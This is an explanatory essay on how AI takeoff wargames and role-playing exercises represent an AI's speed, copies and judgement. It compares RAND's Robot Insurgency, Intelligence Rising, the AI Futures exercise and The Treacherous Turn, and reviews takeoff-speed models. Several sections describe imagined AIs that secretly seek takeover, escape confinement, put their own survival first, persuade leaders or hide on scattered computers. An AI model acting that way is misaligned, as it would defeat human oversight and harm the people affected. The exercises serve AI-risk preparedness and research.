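# Modelling AI Advantages over Humans in Takeoff Scenarios and Wargames

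## What an AI could do better than people, and why that is hard to simulate

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. No one has lived through a whole takeoff, so people who want to prepare for one run wargames, as armed forces and emergency planners already do. Participants take roles in a scenario, make decisions and see what follows. One of the roles is an AI that may think faster than anyone in the room, run as thousands of copies at once and judge plans better than the people planning against it. A human has to play that role, or at least write the rules for it.

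A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides and see the consequences. Older wargames used maps, counters and printed rules, while many now run on computers, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models decide in military scenarios. A tabletop exercise is a wargame that runs mostly on discussion. Participants take roles and talk through what they would do as the organisers release new events. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) describes a typical one about an online influence campaign. It starts with an ambiguous sign that something is wrong, followed by apparent confirmation and then pressure to react. At each stage, participants say how confident they are and what evidence would change their assessment.

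In either format, someone has to decide what each move achieves. This person is the game master in a role-playing game and usually an umpire in a military game. If a player orders a company to cut the power to a data centre, the game master decides whether the power goes off, how long that takes and who notices.

The speed of a takeoff affects a wargame's design from the start, because three-month rounds are little use for a takeoff that is over in a weekend. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a "hard takeoff" as one in which an AI gains advantages so quickly that it becomes a dominant power before people have time to react properly. He regards a rise over hours or weeks as the conservative assumption for safety planning, since it leaves the least time to prepare. But he thinks debates about hard takeoff have distracted people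 from slower cases, in which an AI stays fairly weak for years until a breakthrough suddenly makes it much more powerful.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could far surpass a human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and works best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. The guide compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

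Speed is the easiest of the three to picture. In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces from the book, Bostrom imagines a mind running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and when a friend drops a teacup it watches the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (The hours are a little generous. A fall of one metre takes just under half a second, which at that speed would feel like an hour and a quarter.)

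The closest familiar examples of collective superiority are companies, governments and academic fields, which do work that no single member could. Quality superiority is harder to illustrate, because people could perhaps have thought of any example they can fully follow. Bostrom compares it to the gap between humans and other animals. A dog could not understand a contract even with unlimited time or the help of a thousand other dogs.

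A rulebook can express speed as a *speed ratio*, meaning how many times faster than a person one copy of the AI does the same thinking. It can express collective superiority as a number of *copies*, which are running instances of the AI that can work at the same time. The third advantage is *quality of judgement*, or how good the AI's plans and predictions are, apart from its speed and numbers. A designer can write down a speed ratio of 20 or a count of 50,000 copies and everyone at the table will know roughly what it means, but judgement has no such unit. *Superintelligence 5* similarly remarks that it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a factor.

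Bostrom also distinguishes between what each of the three forms can do directly and what it can do indirectly. He argues that all three have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually be used to build the others. If an exercise gives the AI only speed, its designers should therefore expect the AI's player to use that speed for research into improving the AI in other ways.

Adding more copies may also help less than it seems to. In the guide's example, someone running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a bit sooner than one. A commenter under the guide reported, from four lists of significant advances, that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists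 had taken the easier discoveries, which would produce the same decline. These informal counts from a forum discussion are weak evidence, but on either explanation a designer has no good reason to assume that 50,000 copies would make 50,000 times as much progress as one.

Sotala's list is longer and more mechanical than Bostrom's. He considers any mind that runs on a computer, including a copied human brain, and sorts its possible advantages into four groups.

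Hardware comes first, and small differences add up: over a year, a mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month. Additional processors are a less certain benefit. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed up the whole job by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If nine-tenths of a job can run in parallel and the rest must happen in order, a thousand processors make it about 9.9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. Sotala adds that extra processors can still help a mind take more into account at once, even when it does not reach an answer sooner.

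The second group of advantages is self-improvement. A mind that can read its own code might find a slow procedure and replace it with a better one. To show how much such changes can help, Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which people, working at human speed, improved performance 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

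Sotala includes copying under co-operation, though other lists often treat it separately. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work, while a trained digital mind can be copied as soon as there is hardware to run the copy. Copies that share a single goal would also have no reason to leave the work to others, as people in large groups usually do, and one copy could pass a skill to all the rest.

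The last group consists of human handicaps. When asked how much a company will have grown in five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. A digital mind might never have this habit, or might edit it out. Sotala also writes that people imagine non-human minds as if they were human. He reports work by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil showing that people keep doing this even after explicit instructions to stop. This handicap bears directly on wargames, because a player playing the AI has to imagine a non-human mind.

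Sotala considers it an open question how far any of this would come true, since hardware has to keep improving and many of the other advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. James Bach argued in 2010 that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so advanced AI would only add more of the same. Sotala answers that organisations can add people but cannot make them think faster, that they lose efficiency as they grow, and that small interest groups can capture them. If Bach is right, a large team of clever people with plenty of time is a fair stand-in for an advanced AI in a simulation, but if Sotala is right, such a team lacks several of the things that would make the AI dangerous.

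### The difficulty of playing a smarter mind

Wargames have a good record with new machines. Between the world wars the US Naval War College ran more than a hundred games about a possible war with Japan, often with officers pushing miniature ships across a tiled floor. The designers gave naval aircraft more speed, range and payload than any aircraft of the day had, and the players worked out what to do with them. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific, later said that nothing in the war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. (Pearl Harbor makes this hard to take quite literally.)

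Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain*, a report on an Army conference about wargaming AI, contrasts adding an aircraft carrier to a wargame with making one side smarter. Adding the carrier is fairly simple, because the rules only need to let some ships launch aircraft over a certain distance, with a certain chance of destroying the target. A rule can also make a ship faster, since the player doesn't need to be fast to move it. But a human player does need to think of the AI's plan, and no rule can make them think of what only a smarter mind would. If they could reliably name the move a much better strategist would choose, they would already be that good at strategy.

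Board games are a small, well-documented example. Programs that play chess and Go have made moves that no human player had made before. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which discusses military uses of AI, says one reason is that a program can play millions of rounds of a game, which a person does not have time to do. It also describes Gamebreaker, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2020, which used AI systems to look for imbalances and exploitable rules in simulations, in the hope of finding strategies that commanders would overlook. A strong human player asked to imitate a particular chess or Go program before it existed could have moved faster or consulted friends, but would still have played recognisably human moves.

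The game master can get around this by skipping the plan and specifying only its result, for example that the AI's cyberattack has a nine in ten chance of success. The naval designers could extrapolate such numbers from aircraft that already flew, but for a mind beyond any that exists, the game master has to guess. The guess will then look like a finding to participants when it shows up in the results of the exercise.

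Even if a wargame does produce a brilliant plan, the game master still has to judge it. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*, a companion report from the Army War College, raises the question of what commanders should do with a strategy too complex for humans to understand. A game master would be no better able to understand such a strategy than the commanders, and may well rule it a mistake.

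One option is to have a real AI play the AI's part. In 2019 the US Army held Unified Challenge, an exercise with some 400 players, and had no suitable system ready to help the commanders make sense of their information. "It is extremely difficult to simulate AI without the AI itself," one official told Breaking Defense (2019). That shortage has eased. According to War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, a few of the college's seminars used language models during the 2026 academic year to speed up rulings in a tabletop-style exercise. But a takeoff exercise is about systems more capable than those available when people play it, so a current model would still be less capable than the AI it represents, though the gap may be narrower on some tasks.

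### Two sources of rules

Many of the rules available to designers originated in two attempts to get around this difficulty without having to build anything smarter than a person.

The 2019 Army War College conference brought together about two dozen officers and civilian experts. Liptak, in *The [AI]nformation battlespace*, writes as a participant. Andrew Hill, who held the college's chair of strategic leadership, led the two-day event, and the guests included journalists, the science-fiction writer Linda Nagata and a historian of the online game *EVE Online*. Their task was to set up a wargame between two adversaries, one with an AI in charge of command and control. Breaking Defense reports that the college wanted ideas its own designers could turn into a computer simulation or a tabletop exercise within ten months and without new money, and that it hoped the game would persuade senior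 leaders to pay for something larger.

On the first day the groups went through the Army's nine principles of war, such as surprise and unity of command, and asked how AI would affect each. They broadly agreed that its greatest asset would be how fast it handles information. On the second day they worked on how to simulate that. They mostly proposed giving the human players on the AI's side material help, such as more time, more people or fresher information. These proposals approximate speed and numbers well, but they do much less to simulate the advantage that Breaking Defense calls crucial, the ability to think of strategies no human could. Hill later left for the private sector and, according to Liptak, the planned games were not going to happen, so the conference produced suggestions from experienced people but no results from play.

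In a post on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, sketched a role-playing game similar to *Dungeons & Dragons* in which the players together act as an AI that secretly wants to take over the world. The game master runs everything else, including the company that built the AI, its scientists and the politicians in Washington. Kokotajlo matched a rule to each advantage. The players can pause the game to represent speed, go into separate rooms to represent copies that cannot communicate with one another, and undo what they have just done to represent better judgement. He offered the game as an idea for someone to develop and playtest. It covers quality more directly than the conference did, because undoing a bad move gives the players some of the benefit of foresight even if they have none.

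### Errors in both directions

An exercise that makes the AI too weak gives people false reassurance. This is the more likely mistake when the player treats the AI as a bright colleague with a fast computer, as Sotala's point about human-centred thinking suggests players will. The human team might notice the plot in round three, switch the machine off and go home believing that its procedures work, when the exercise has shown only that this player didn't think of a way past them. Kokotajlo hoped his game would cure players of the belief that they can always just pull the plug.

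Making the AI too strong causes a different problem. If every safeguard fails because the AI is assumed to be clever enough to defeat it, participants learn only that nothing can be done, not which safeguard held out longest or how much an extra month of warning would have helped. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* draws on older wargaming literature for the principle that a scenario needs plausible limits and meaningful choices, and an all-powerful opponent removes both. Liptak's group kept both in its game, where the human team was at a disadvantage but could still plant false information, interfere with the AI's infrastructure or look for weaknesses in how the AI processed what it saw. Players also tend to lose interest in a contest they cannot win, as a reader objected in a comment on Kokotajlo's post.

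If designers overstate the AI's abilities as a precaution, players who rehearse only that case will not have practised for a slower takeoff, in which they could do more. Sotala has the same reservation about assuming a hard takeoff, though he calls it the conservative guess. A single exercise can also make the AI too strong in one respect and too weak in another. For example, an AI might complete a year of weapons research between two sentences of the game master's narration, then fall for a bluff that an ordinary diplomat would have spotted. This AI is too fast and has too little judgement, and the final score doesn't show which error decided the game.

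## Choosing the kind of exercise

The question an exercise is meant to answer determines which of the AI's advantages it has to represent. If a government wants to know whether its ministers could agree within a week to shut down part of the power grid, the organisers can write an alarming attack themselves, because it hardly matters how the AI thought of it. If the organisers want to know how an AI might escape from a company's data centre, someone has to come up with the escape route during play, so judgement is the advantage that matters most. To find out whether a licensing law would help more than an extra month of warning, they need to test both against the same AI, with the same speed and numbers in each game. Otherwise, no one can tell whether the law made the difference.

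*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a classification of policy games by Bartels that roughly fits these purposes. Innovation games are used to look for options that nobody has considered, alternative-conditions games to compare what people decide in different circumstances, and evaluation games to judge participants' decisions against a standard. Bartels also includes a category for games that draw out how experts think a problem works. An exercise that looks for an AI's escape route is an innovation game in which a person plays an AI that is supposed to be cleverer than they are.

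Time and money also limit the choice. A decision game takes an hour or two. A facilitator describes a situation and asks participants what they would do and why. Often no one has to rule on the answers, because the story continues the same way whatever participants say. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week, needs a staff of umpires and note-takers, and may take over a year to plan. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that the extra detail is not always worth the time and money, and that a decision game can help identify which scenarios deserve a longer exercise.

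### Writing the AI into the scenario

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has an exercise about rogue AI that takes only two hours. In Robot Insurgency, ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. Participants need no preparation, so RAND can repeat the exercise with many groups. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025.

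The exercise has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. No one knows who did it. In the second, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through digital systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate with anyone. The story is set 12 to 18 months after the day of play, and participants should assume that computer systems will be about as vulnerable then as they are now.

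No one plays the agents. The designers wrote both turns beforehand, so the committee cannot prevent the second by doing well in the first. In this respect the exercise is closer to a decision game than to most tabletop exercises. It shows the agents' speed through how much they do in a week and their numbers through how far they have spread, but it shows almost none of their judgement, because no one adapts their actions to what the committee does. If the committee isolates a data centre, for example, no one responds by trying a different one.

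That was enough for RAND's purpose, which was to learn what officials would want to know and have ready in such a crisis. All four groups argued about who was responsible, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. Participants would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and would have wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. Against a rogue AI, they would have needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They therefore asked for faster ways to trace an attack and looked for measures that would make sense whoever was behind it, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how best to do so. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. These findings depend little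 on exactly how fast the agents think.

Another result depends on how far the designers decided the rogue AI would spread. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. If the designers had let the agents reach a tenth as many systems in that week, participants might well have been more hopeful, and the exercise provides no evidence about which version is more realistic.

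Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view and plan to judge which policies are best only after many more runs. They also made small changes to the scenario along the way, and the groups differed a good deal. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations and 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom were in the fourth run. A possible follow-up would come closer to testing policy by having participants face the same crisis again, but with a way to trace the attack quickly or with better-protected infrastructure.

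### Treating the AI as a technology

In Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017, the players build an AI, but again no one plays it. Two teams run governments, such as the United States and China, and two run technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team can take two policy actions, which it describes in its own words. It also divides its research effort among the projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on others. Teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its scores for soft, military and cyber power.

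The tree has four levels. The top level is *radically transformative AI*, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be a single system that pursues goals or a collection of separate AI services. A dice roll then determines whether it is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted about four and a half hours on average. Most had eight to 12 players, though up to 60 people took part at conferences. *AGI development role playing game*, a write-up by one player, describes a version for eight to 20 people with five rounds, each covering three years. Rounds that long leave room for elections and treaties, but they are far too long for a fast takeoff.

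The game represents the AI's advantages only as benefits to the teams. Teams do not track a speed ratio or a number of copies. Later in the game, for example, new AI capabilities let teams build more cyber power, and some research projects increase a team's capacity for further AI research. Dice determine whether the finished AI turns against the people who built it.

More than one team often reached the top level on the final turn, and each then rolled separately for safety. A single unsafe system spoiled the ending for everyone, so each additional winner made a good ending less likely. (Hypothetically, if each system had a 70% chance of being safe, three systems would all be safe only about a third of the time.) When one bloc led in AI research and the other in hacking, the bloc with better hackers often stole the other's research. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race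 attacked the leader. Governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared, and agreements that the teams negotiated in a hurry at the end often broke down.

The game is well suited to showing how people behave in a race like this, but it is a poor way to measure how dangerous the AI is. A facilitator who made the safety roll easier would see fewer catastrophes even if every player made the same decisions.

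Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence, which comes from the recollections of three facilitators who also helped to design the game and write the study. The facilitators have record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, shared lessons as they went along, and sometimes ruled differently on the safety of an advanced AI. Many of the players came from circles already interested in AI risk. In the 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that even American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties; playing an AI is presumably harder.

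### Giving the AI a player

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, runs an exercise in which a person plays the AI. The exercise grew out of the group's forecast *AI 2027*, in which AI systems become so good at AI research that superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in one game, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, with roles including the US president, the president's chief of staff, and the entire AI safety community, which one person represented. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace of the forecast.

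Adler began by rolling dice for the AI's values and got an AI that was not evil but, if forced to choose, would put its own survival above doing right by humanity. The dice could also have produced an AI that wants what people want, so the exercise doesn't assume its own conclusion. But rolling for values doesn't make the player any more capable, and Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. The player also has only half an hour to think through a three-month round, in which a hypothetical AI with a speed ratio of 20 would do five years of thinking.

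Two other games of the exercise ended in opposite ways, according to someone who played in both. In the first, the US government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, everyone else behaved roughly as expected, and the AIs won easily.

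China had less to bargain with, because the United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. A US government likely to win the race can offer China a share of the benefits in return for a pause, but China had nothing comparable to offer an American government that didn't want to stop. Even an economic partner like Brazil would not back China's proposal, for fear of opposing the United States. The story also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

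Two games can't establish that a pause works if the Americans lead it and fails if the Chinese do. The AIs in the two games may also have had different goals, because the exercise has the AI's player draw them from a range that includes friendly, hostile and mixed ones. A safer conclusion is that assumptions about the humans can decide the outcome of an exercise that is supposed to be about the AI.

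The same participant came away thinking that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion before it was superhuman at it. It would advise everyone who mattered and exploit the quarrels between them. But the participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. Having someone play the AI does not settle this, because a human player cannot be more persuasive than a human, so at some point someone has to rule that the president believes what the AI tells him.

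Copies are easier to handle. In the game that the AIs won, copies running on one company's computers had essentially the same standing instructions, so the players could treat them as a single faction. It made up a fifth of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the world's computing power and money, so modelling that world as a handful of factions is a fair simplification. One reader of the account expected thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, and an exercise about that world would need a different rule.

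The humans sometimes lose such a game only because the players expect the AI to win. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a wargame whose players included well-known AI thinkers and senior figures from government. The AI went rogue so openly that the players had the clearest warning they could have hoped for, but they took a few months to shut it down worldwide. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. At the end the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps in some way they would never think of. The slow shutdown is useful to planners because it suggests preparing a faster one. The defeat was the players' opinion about what a superintelligence would do after the game stopped, which they could have held without playing.

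### Making everyone the AI

In *The Treacherous Turn*, a published role-playing game that grew out of Kokotajlo's sketch, all the players are the AI and the game master runs the humans. The game's *Downloads* page offers a four-chapter rulebook, last updated in August 2023, and a short scenario for beginners. In the scenario, the AI was built to play games and scores points for expressions of human happiness. According to *AI takeover tabletop RPG The Treacherous Turn*, a call for playtesters, the AI works in a nursing home and has noticed what looks like a vast game world outside. The players try to get the AI into that world.

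The scenario begins with the AI in confinement, so the players have to work out how it escapes, whereas in Robot Insurgency the escape has already happened when the game starts. The AI specialises in what the game calls physical, agentic and epistemic theory but has no digital theory, although many of the obstacles are digital. Players who would normally begin by hacking something have to look for another way out, perhaps through the people around them. A designer looking for new threats could limit the AI's abilities in the same way to steer players away from familiar routes.

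The web tool for The Treacherous Turn has a tracker for compute, or processing power. Players use it mostly in the game's long mode, where time advances in turns and they spend compute points on computational actions. In Kokotajlo's original sketch, a fast enough AI could do a year's research in an instant. Compute points limit such work, so the players have to choose what the AI thinks about. Each player typically manages one of the AI's specialisations, so the group plays a single mind divided by subject rather than several identical copies. Several people planning together will probably foresee more than one person would.

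The humans in this game are only as capable as the game master, who plays all of the AI's opponents while also running the game. In the AI Futures exercise, by contrast, a whole table of people may be trying to catch the AI. This game's designers put fun first because they believed no one would learn anything from a game that no one wanted to play. In the beginner's scenario, progress comes easily, and the game rewards players for taking risks and trying outlandish plans. This is a good way to draw out ideas, but a plan's success in this scenario is little evidence that it would work in reality.

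The other game in Kokotajlo's post, *Two AI risk related game design ideas*, deals with judgement more directly. It modifies *StarCraft*, a computer strategy game, so that anyone who builds a supercomputer brings in a more skilled player, who starts with only that supercomputer. The newcomer may be on the builder's side, or may win only if everyone else loses, and only the newcomer knows which. Building alignment research centres beforehand makes a hostile newcomer less likely. The builder can lend the newcomer troops, and can also station tanks around the supercomputer in case the newcomer is hostile.

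The AI in this game has better judgement than the people who summoned it because a better player makes its decisions. This works because *StarCraft* players are ranked. There is no ranking for skill at taking over a country, so an exercise about real institutions could not choose its AI player in the same way. It could still give the AI to the most experienced strategist available and the defence to less experienced people, so that the gap in judgement would at least favour the AI.

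### Matching the format to the purpose

The four exercises that people can already play represent the AI's advantages in quite different ways.

| Exercise | Time and players | Speed | Copies | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Two hours, 10–16 players | How much the agents do in a week | How far the agents have spread | None during play |
| Intelligence Rising | About 4.5 hours, usually 8–12 players | Faster progress in AI research | No separate rule | Human teams make the plans, and dice decide whether the AI is safe |
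| AI Futures exercise | 30-minute rounds, about 12 players | Capability grows at the pace of a forecast | A few large factions | As good as the AI's player |
| The Treacherous Turn | A campaign with one game master | Compute points and turns | Players share one AI by specialisation | As good as the players' joint planning |

A scripted exercise like Robot Insurgency is usually the right choice for training officials. It takes two hours, which is short enough for senior officials to attend, and the organisers can make sure that everyone faces the decision they need to practise. In a freer game, a clever opening move might prevent the crisis and leave the officials with nothing to do. Officials may mistake the script for a forecast, but organisers can reduce this risk by explaining afterwards which events they chose and how else the scenario might have gone.

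If the purpose is to find threat paths, someone has to play the AI. *The Treacherous Turn* has the most people working on the AI's plans, so it is a good place to start. The AI Futures exercise can then show whether a plan works when other people are trying to stop it. These games are probably better in person. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that players were more inventive in the same room, and that it was easier to keep track of the world's overall state. A plan that works in both games still needs to be checked by people who know the systems it relies on, such as a data centre's security staff. If the players find no plan, that is only weak evidence of safety.

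Comparing policies is the hardest of the three. Dice and the facilitator's rulings add a lot of noise to Intelligence Rising, even though its numbers for resources and fixed technology tree make it look like the natural candidate. Suppose that catastrophe follows in 50% of games under one policy and 30% under another, a difference governments would care about. Organisers would need roughly 90 games under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test. The total of 180 is about four times as many games as Gruetzemacher and colleagues had after almost four years. A computer model could play that many in minutes, but without people making the decisions.

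With only a few games, organisers will learn more from how the policy changed what people did than from who won. The follow-up that Smith and colleagues suggest suits this because it changes one thing in a crisis and keeps the rest the same. It also lets a designer combine formats. An escape route that players find in *The Treacherous Turn* could open a two-hour exercise for ministers, which some groups would play with the licensing law in force and others with an extra month of warning.

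## Setting how capable the AI is in each round

A capability schedule lists what the AI can do in each round of an exercise. At the start of round three, for example, the game master might announce that the AI can now finish a month-long software project without help but still can't run a factory. Everyone plans around these announcements, so a schedule that moves too fast or too slowly can determine the outcome before the players act.

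A schedule that the designer fixes in advance is the easiest to run. The AI Futures exercise comes close to this, since its AI improves at the pace of a forecast. Every group then faces the same AI, which makes games easier to compare. But if the designer hasn't written a rule for shutdowns, players who shut down half of the company's computers will see the AI improve on schedule and conclude that shutdowns are useless.

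In Intelligence Rising, the players' investments determine how quickly AI advances, because teams that put more effort into research move up the technology tree sooner. Players' policies can therefore change the pace of progress, but two groups will soon face different AIs. The designer also has to decide how much progress a unit of research produces, which requires assumptions about how takeoff works.

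A computer model turns the theory into calculations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where visitors can enter their own assumptions and see how quickly AI would improve. The AI Futures Project runs a similar site, and in August 2026 it began explicitly simulating the training of the leading AI model, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. A game master could enter the players' decisions between rounds and use the result to set the AI's abilities for the next round. But few game masters could explain the result to a player who objects to it.

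A compromise that will suit most exercises is for the designer to write the schedule in months of progress instead of calendar dates, and to use a simple rule to set how many months of progress the AI makes in each round.

### How research on AI speeds itself up

That rule requires a number called the *research multiplier*, which is how many months of ordinary progress an AI company makes per calendar month. Ordinary progress is what the company's human researchers would achieve without AI help. With a multiplier of 2, the company makes six months of ordinary progress in a three-month round. The AI Futures Project used to call this the progress multiplier and now calls it AI R&D uplift.

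The multiplier is usually much lower than the speed ratio. An AI that thinks 20 times as fast as a researcher may only double the pace of research, because it still has to wait for experiments, which use computing power. Work outside the laboratory adds further delays. The multiplier also differs from *coding uplift*, which is how much faster AI makes the company's programmers, because programming is only part of research.

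Most takeoff models describe the same loop. AI does research, the research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. What holds the loop back is that ideas tend to get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an equation that, in slightly simpler notation, looks like this:

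rate of improvement = *k* × *A*ᵃ × *F*ᵇ

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *F* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* is below 1 if each further 1% improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent *b* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts.

Suppose AI now does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the amount of thinking is the only limit on progress. If the algorithms become twice as good, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so *F* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A* raised to the power *a* + *b* − 1. If *a* + *b* is greater than 1, growth speeds up as the algorithms improve, which people call an intelligence explosion. If it is less than 1, growth slows down even though AI does all the research.

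Researchers often express the same condition using *r* = *b*/(1 − *a*), which is how many times the algorithms double in quality for each doubling of research effort. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites Ho and Whitfill, who found central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research, though from limited data.

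Both ends of that range imply acceleration, but they make for quite different exercises. Assume that *b* is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, and with *r* at 1.9 it takes 72% as long. The first four doublings take about 20 months in the slower case and 16 in the faster one, so players could hardly tell the two apart in the first year. But ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 38 months in the slower case and only 21 in the faster one. (Taken literally, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, so it must stop being accurate somewhere before that.)

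### From Davidson's model to the current ones

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His model estimates how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI, using the human brain as a guide. It then divides software and hardware research into many tasks that AI gradually takes over. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that the step from 20% to 100% would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. A game covering those four years in three-month rounds would have 16 rounds.

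With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His idea of automating research task by task is still in use, but a designer shouldn't copy his dates.

Forethought, a research organisation, examined whether better software could produce an intelligence explosion without additional chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that it could, because the feedback from automated research might outweigh diminishing returns. In a later Forethought estimate, Davidson and Houlden treated improvements in AI as additional researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project thinks this is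 an unnatural unit and expects an explosion to come mainly from better *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

The AI Futures Project's own model therefore has three separate stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, its research taste catches up with the best human researcher's, which makes it a *superhuman AI researcher* that can replace the human research staff. In the third, it improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Coding matters less and less over these stages, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments long before it runs short of code.

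In the December 2025 version, improvements in taste were enough to make each doubling of the multiplier faster than the last in 38% of simulations. With the median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving. This was much more cautious than the model behind *AI 2027*, in which each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The older model left out the computing power that experiments need and didn't properly account for diminishing returns. In effect, it assumed that a permanent multiplier of 2 would double the rate of progress forever. A designer who uses the same multiplier in every round makes the same assumption, which is fine for a one-year game but overstates progress in a ten-year one.

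The forecasts from this model have changed a lot quickly. In December 2025 Kokotajlo put the median date for full automation of coding in late 2029, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, in 2027. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a simpler model in February whose forecast is several years later (*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, 2026). That model doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, so it can help date the start of a takeoff but not the rounds that follow.

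The AI Futures forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows AI down. This makes them less useful as predictions but more useful for a wargame, where the players should decide whether to slow AI down.

### Does research need more computing power?

The equation above assumes that thinking is the only limit on research, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. People disagree about how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. This may be the most important setting in the schedule, since an AI company could gain millions of automated researchers much faster than it could build data centres.

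Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is above 1, a company can replace most of its experiments with more thought, for example by designing each experiment more carefully. When it is below 1, additional researchers soon sit idle waiting for results. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, if a company gives both inputs equal weight and multiplies its research labour by 1,000 without adding computing power, its research effort grows about 330-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, twofold at 0.5, and not at all at zero.

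Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the real value from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted their spending towards computing as it became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that an explosion is at least possible without more chips. But as AI models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow too. When they measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that reading, more thinking produces no extra progress without more large experiments.

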